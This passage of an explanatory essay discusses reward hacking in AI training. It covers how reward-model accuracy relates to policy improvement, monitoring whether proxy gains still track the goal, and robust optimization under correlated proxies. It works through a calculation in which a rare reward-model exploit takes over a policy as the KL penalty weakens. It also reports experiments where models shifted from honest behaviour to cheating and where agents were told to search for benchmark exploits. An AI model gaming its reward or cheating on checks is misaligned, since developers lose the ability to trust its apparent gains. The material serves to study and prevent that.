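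The difference between selection and training could explain this contrast, but other explanations are possible. For example, a reward model that suits one policy may give another too little to learn from.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker relationship in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to stand in for true quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

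Their explanation is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although mistakes have different effects on training:

- **A high reward for a bad answer** can lead to reward hacking. Even a middling reward can slow training if the bad answer is common at the start.
- **A wrong reward that is still below the policy's average** usually does no harm, because training doesn't make that answer more common.
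- **A wrong reward for a very rare answer** has little effect at first, since the policy hardly ever gives that answer.
- **Too low a reward for a mediocre answer** can help, because it stops the policy from settling for that answer when a better one exists.

Shang and colleagues demonstrated the last effect by training a model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for each instruction followed could leave the model following only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward worked well. Whether the proxy held therefore depended on what the model could already do.

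They also devised a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted training results better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly than those of other benchmarks with results from both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Benchmarks can therefore improve, but the only way to check one is to optimize some policies and evaluate their answers, as Lamparth and colleagues also recommend.

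### Checking that gains still match

A proxy that passes these tests at the start of training may fail later. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues that this is why correlation is the wrong thing to look at. A Watt governor continually adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand, and the two stay matched only while the mechanism works. Optimizing a proxy also relies on feedback. Developers keep a change when it improves the proxy, hoping it has improved the goal too. They need to know whether the next gain in the proxy will bring a gain in the goal.

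A developer who compares the goal only at the start and end of a run can miss a recent decline. On the circle, raising x from 0.5 to 1.2 raised the goal overall, but the last step, from 1 to 1.2, lowered it by 0.05. A developer who compared the goal before and after that step would know to stop.

This check can require many measurements. If the goal varies between cases with a standard deviation of 1, a developer needs about 3,200 measurements before the step and 3,200 after it for a fall of 0.05 in the average to be twice its standard error. The check also detects a failure only once it has begun. That may be good enough for a chatbot that is slowly becoming wordier, because the developer can go back to an earlier version, but it does not protect against a single action that does irreversible harm.

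### Training against every reward that fits the data

Developers who don't know how the proxy will fail can also train a policy that would do reasonably well across the possible failures. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy whose behaviour is acceptable. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that this policy produces. Many different true rewards would fit that assumption, and their method looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them.

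The proxy and the true reward are both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The new policy's true reward is then at least

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²),

where P is its average proxy reward and D measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy's (the chi-squared divergence). D can never be less than P², because raising the proxy requires some change in behaviour. The second term is a penalty for any change beyond that minimum.

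If r = 0.6 and a policy raises the proxy by 0.5 with the smallest possible change in behaviour, D is 0.25, the penalty is zero, and the true reward rises by at least 0.30. That is r times the proxy gain, the same result as selection gave in the joint normal example. If D is 0.50 for the same proxy gain, the lower limit on the change in true reward is −0.10, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaced.

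Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings, including traffic control, pandemic policy and a small language-model task. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes all movement away from the reference policy. The new method's policies did better than ORPO's under the worst-case reward and about as well under the true reward.

The guarantee depends on knowing r, which developers usually don't. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across settings, and they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way of choosing r. The guarantee also covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy wouldn't do, because the correlation places no limit on how bad other actions could be. The method uses a separate neural network to detect unfamiliar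 behaviour, and that network can miss rare cases.

These restrictions explain how the method can work without any knowledge of the causal graph. The method keeps the policy close to the behaviour for which the correlation was measured, where causes, effects and common-cause correlates are all useful for predicting the goal. But it also rules out new behaviour that would have been better.

### What a test at low pressure can miss

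All of these tests observe what people or policies have done so far. A stronger optimizer may do something else.

A short calculation shows how abruptly that can happen. Under the KL penalty used in RLHF, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 7 points more than the others, which all score the same.

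| Strength of the penalty, β | Share of answers that exploit the flaw |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.33 | 99.9% |

A developer who trains a policy with β = 1 and reads 100 of its answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no exploit. If the developer then halves the penalty, the exploit becomes the policy's most common behaviour. The reward model and its accuracy on the original model's answers are the same in every row.

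Shang and colleagues' result on rare answers has a similar limit. They prove that mistakes in the rewards for such answers hardly affect the policy if the answers are rare enough at the start, but the longer training lasts, the rarer they have to be. In the simplest version of their model, the starting probability the proof allows shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 with each additional unit of training time. The guarantee therefore doesn't last indefinitely, though the bound is cautious and real policies may stay safe for longer.

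Actual training runs can also look safe shortly before they go wrong. In Wu and Tang's experiments, a check at step 20 would have been reassuring because the model was still in its honest phase, but successful cheating took over soon afterward.

Developers can look for ways to game a proxy before an optimizer finds them. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends "pre-gaming", or imagining how people could game a metric before adopting it. For example, a teacher may notice that students who ask questions learn more, and decide to give marks for each question they ask. A few minutes' thought would suggest that students will start asking pointless questions, which could leave the class learning less than before.

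AI developers can have an agent search for ways to cheat, as Bercovich and colleagues did when they told models to cheat on benchmark tasks. If the agent finds one, the developers can block it before training begins. A failed search shows only that an agent with that ability, those tools and that much time did not find a way to cheat. The policy they then train may become more capable than that agent.
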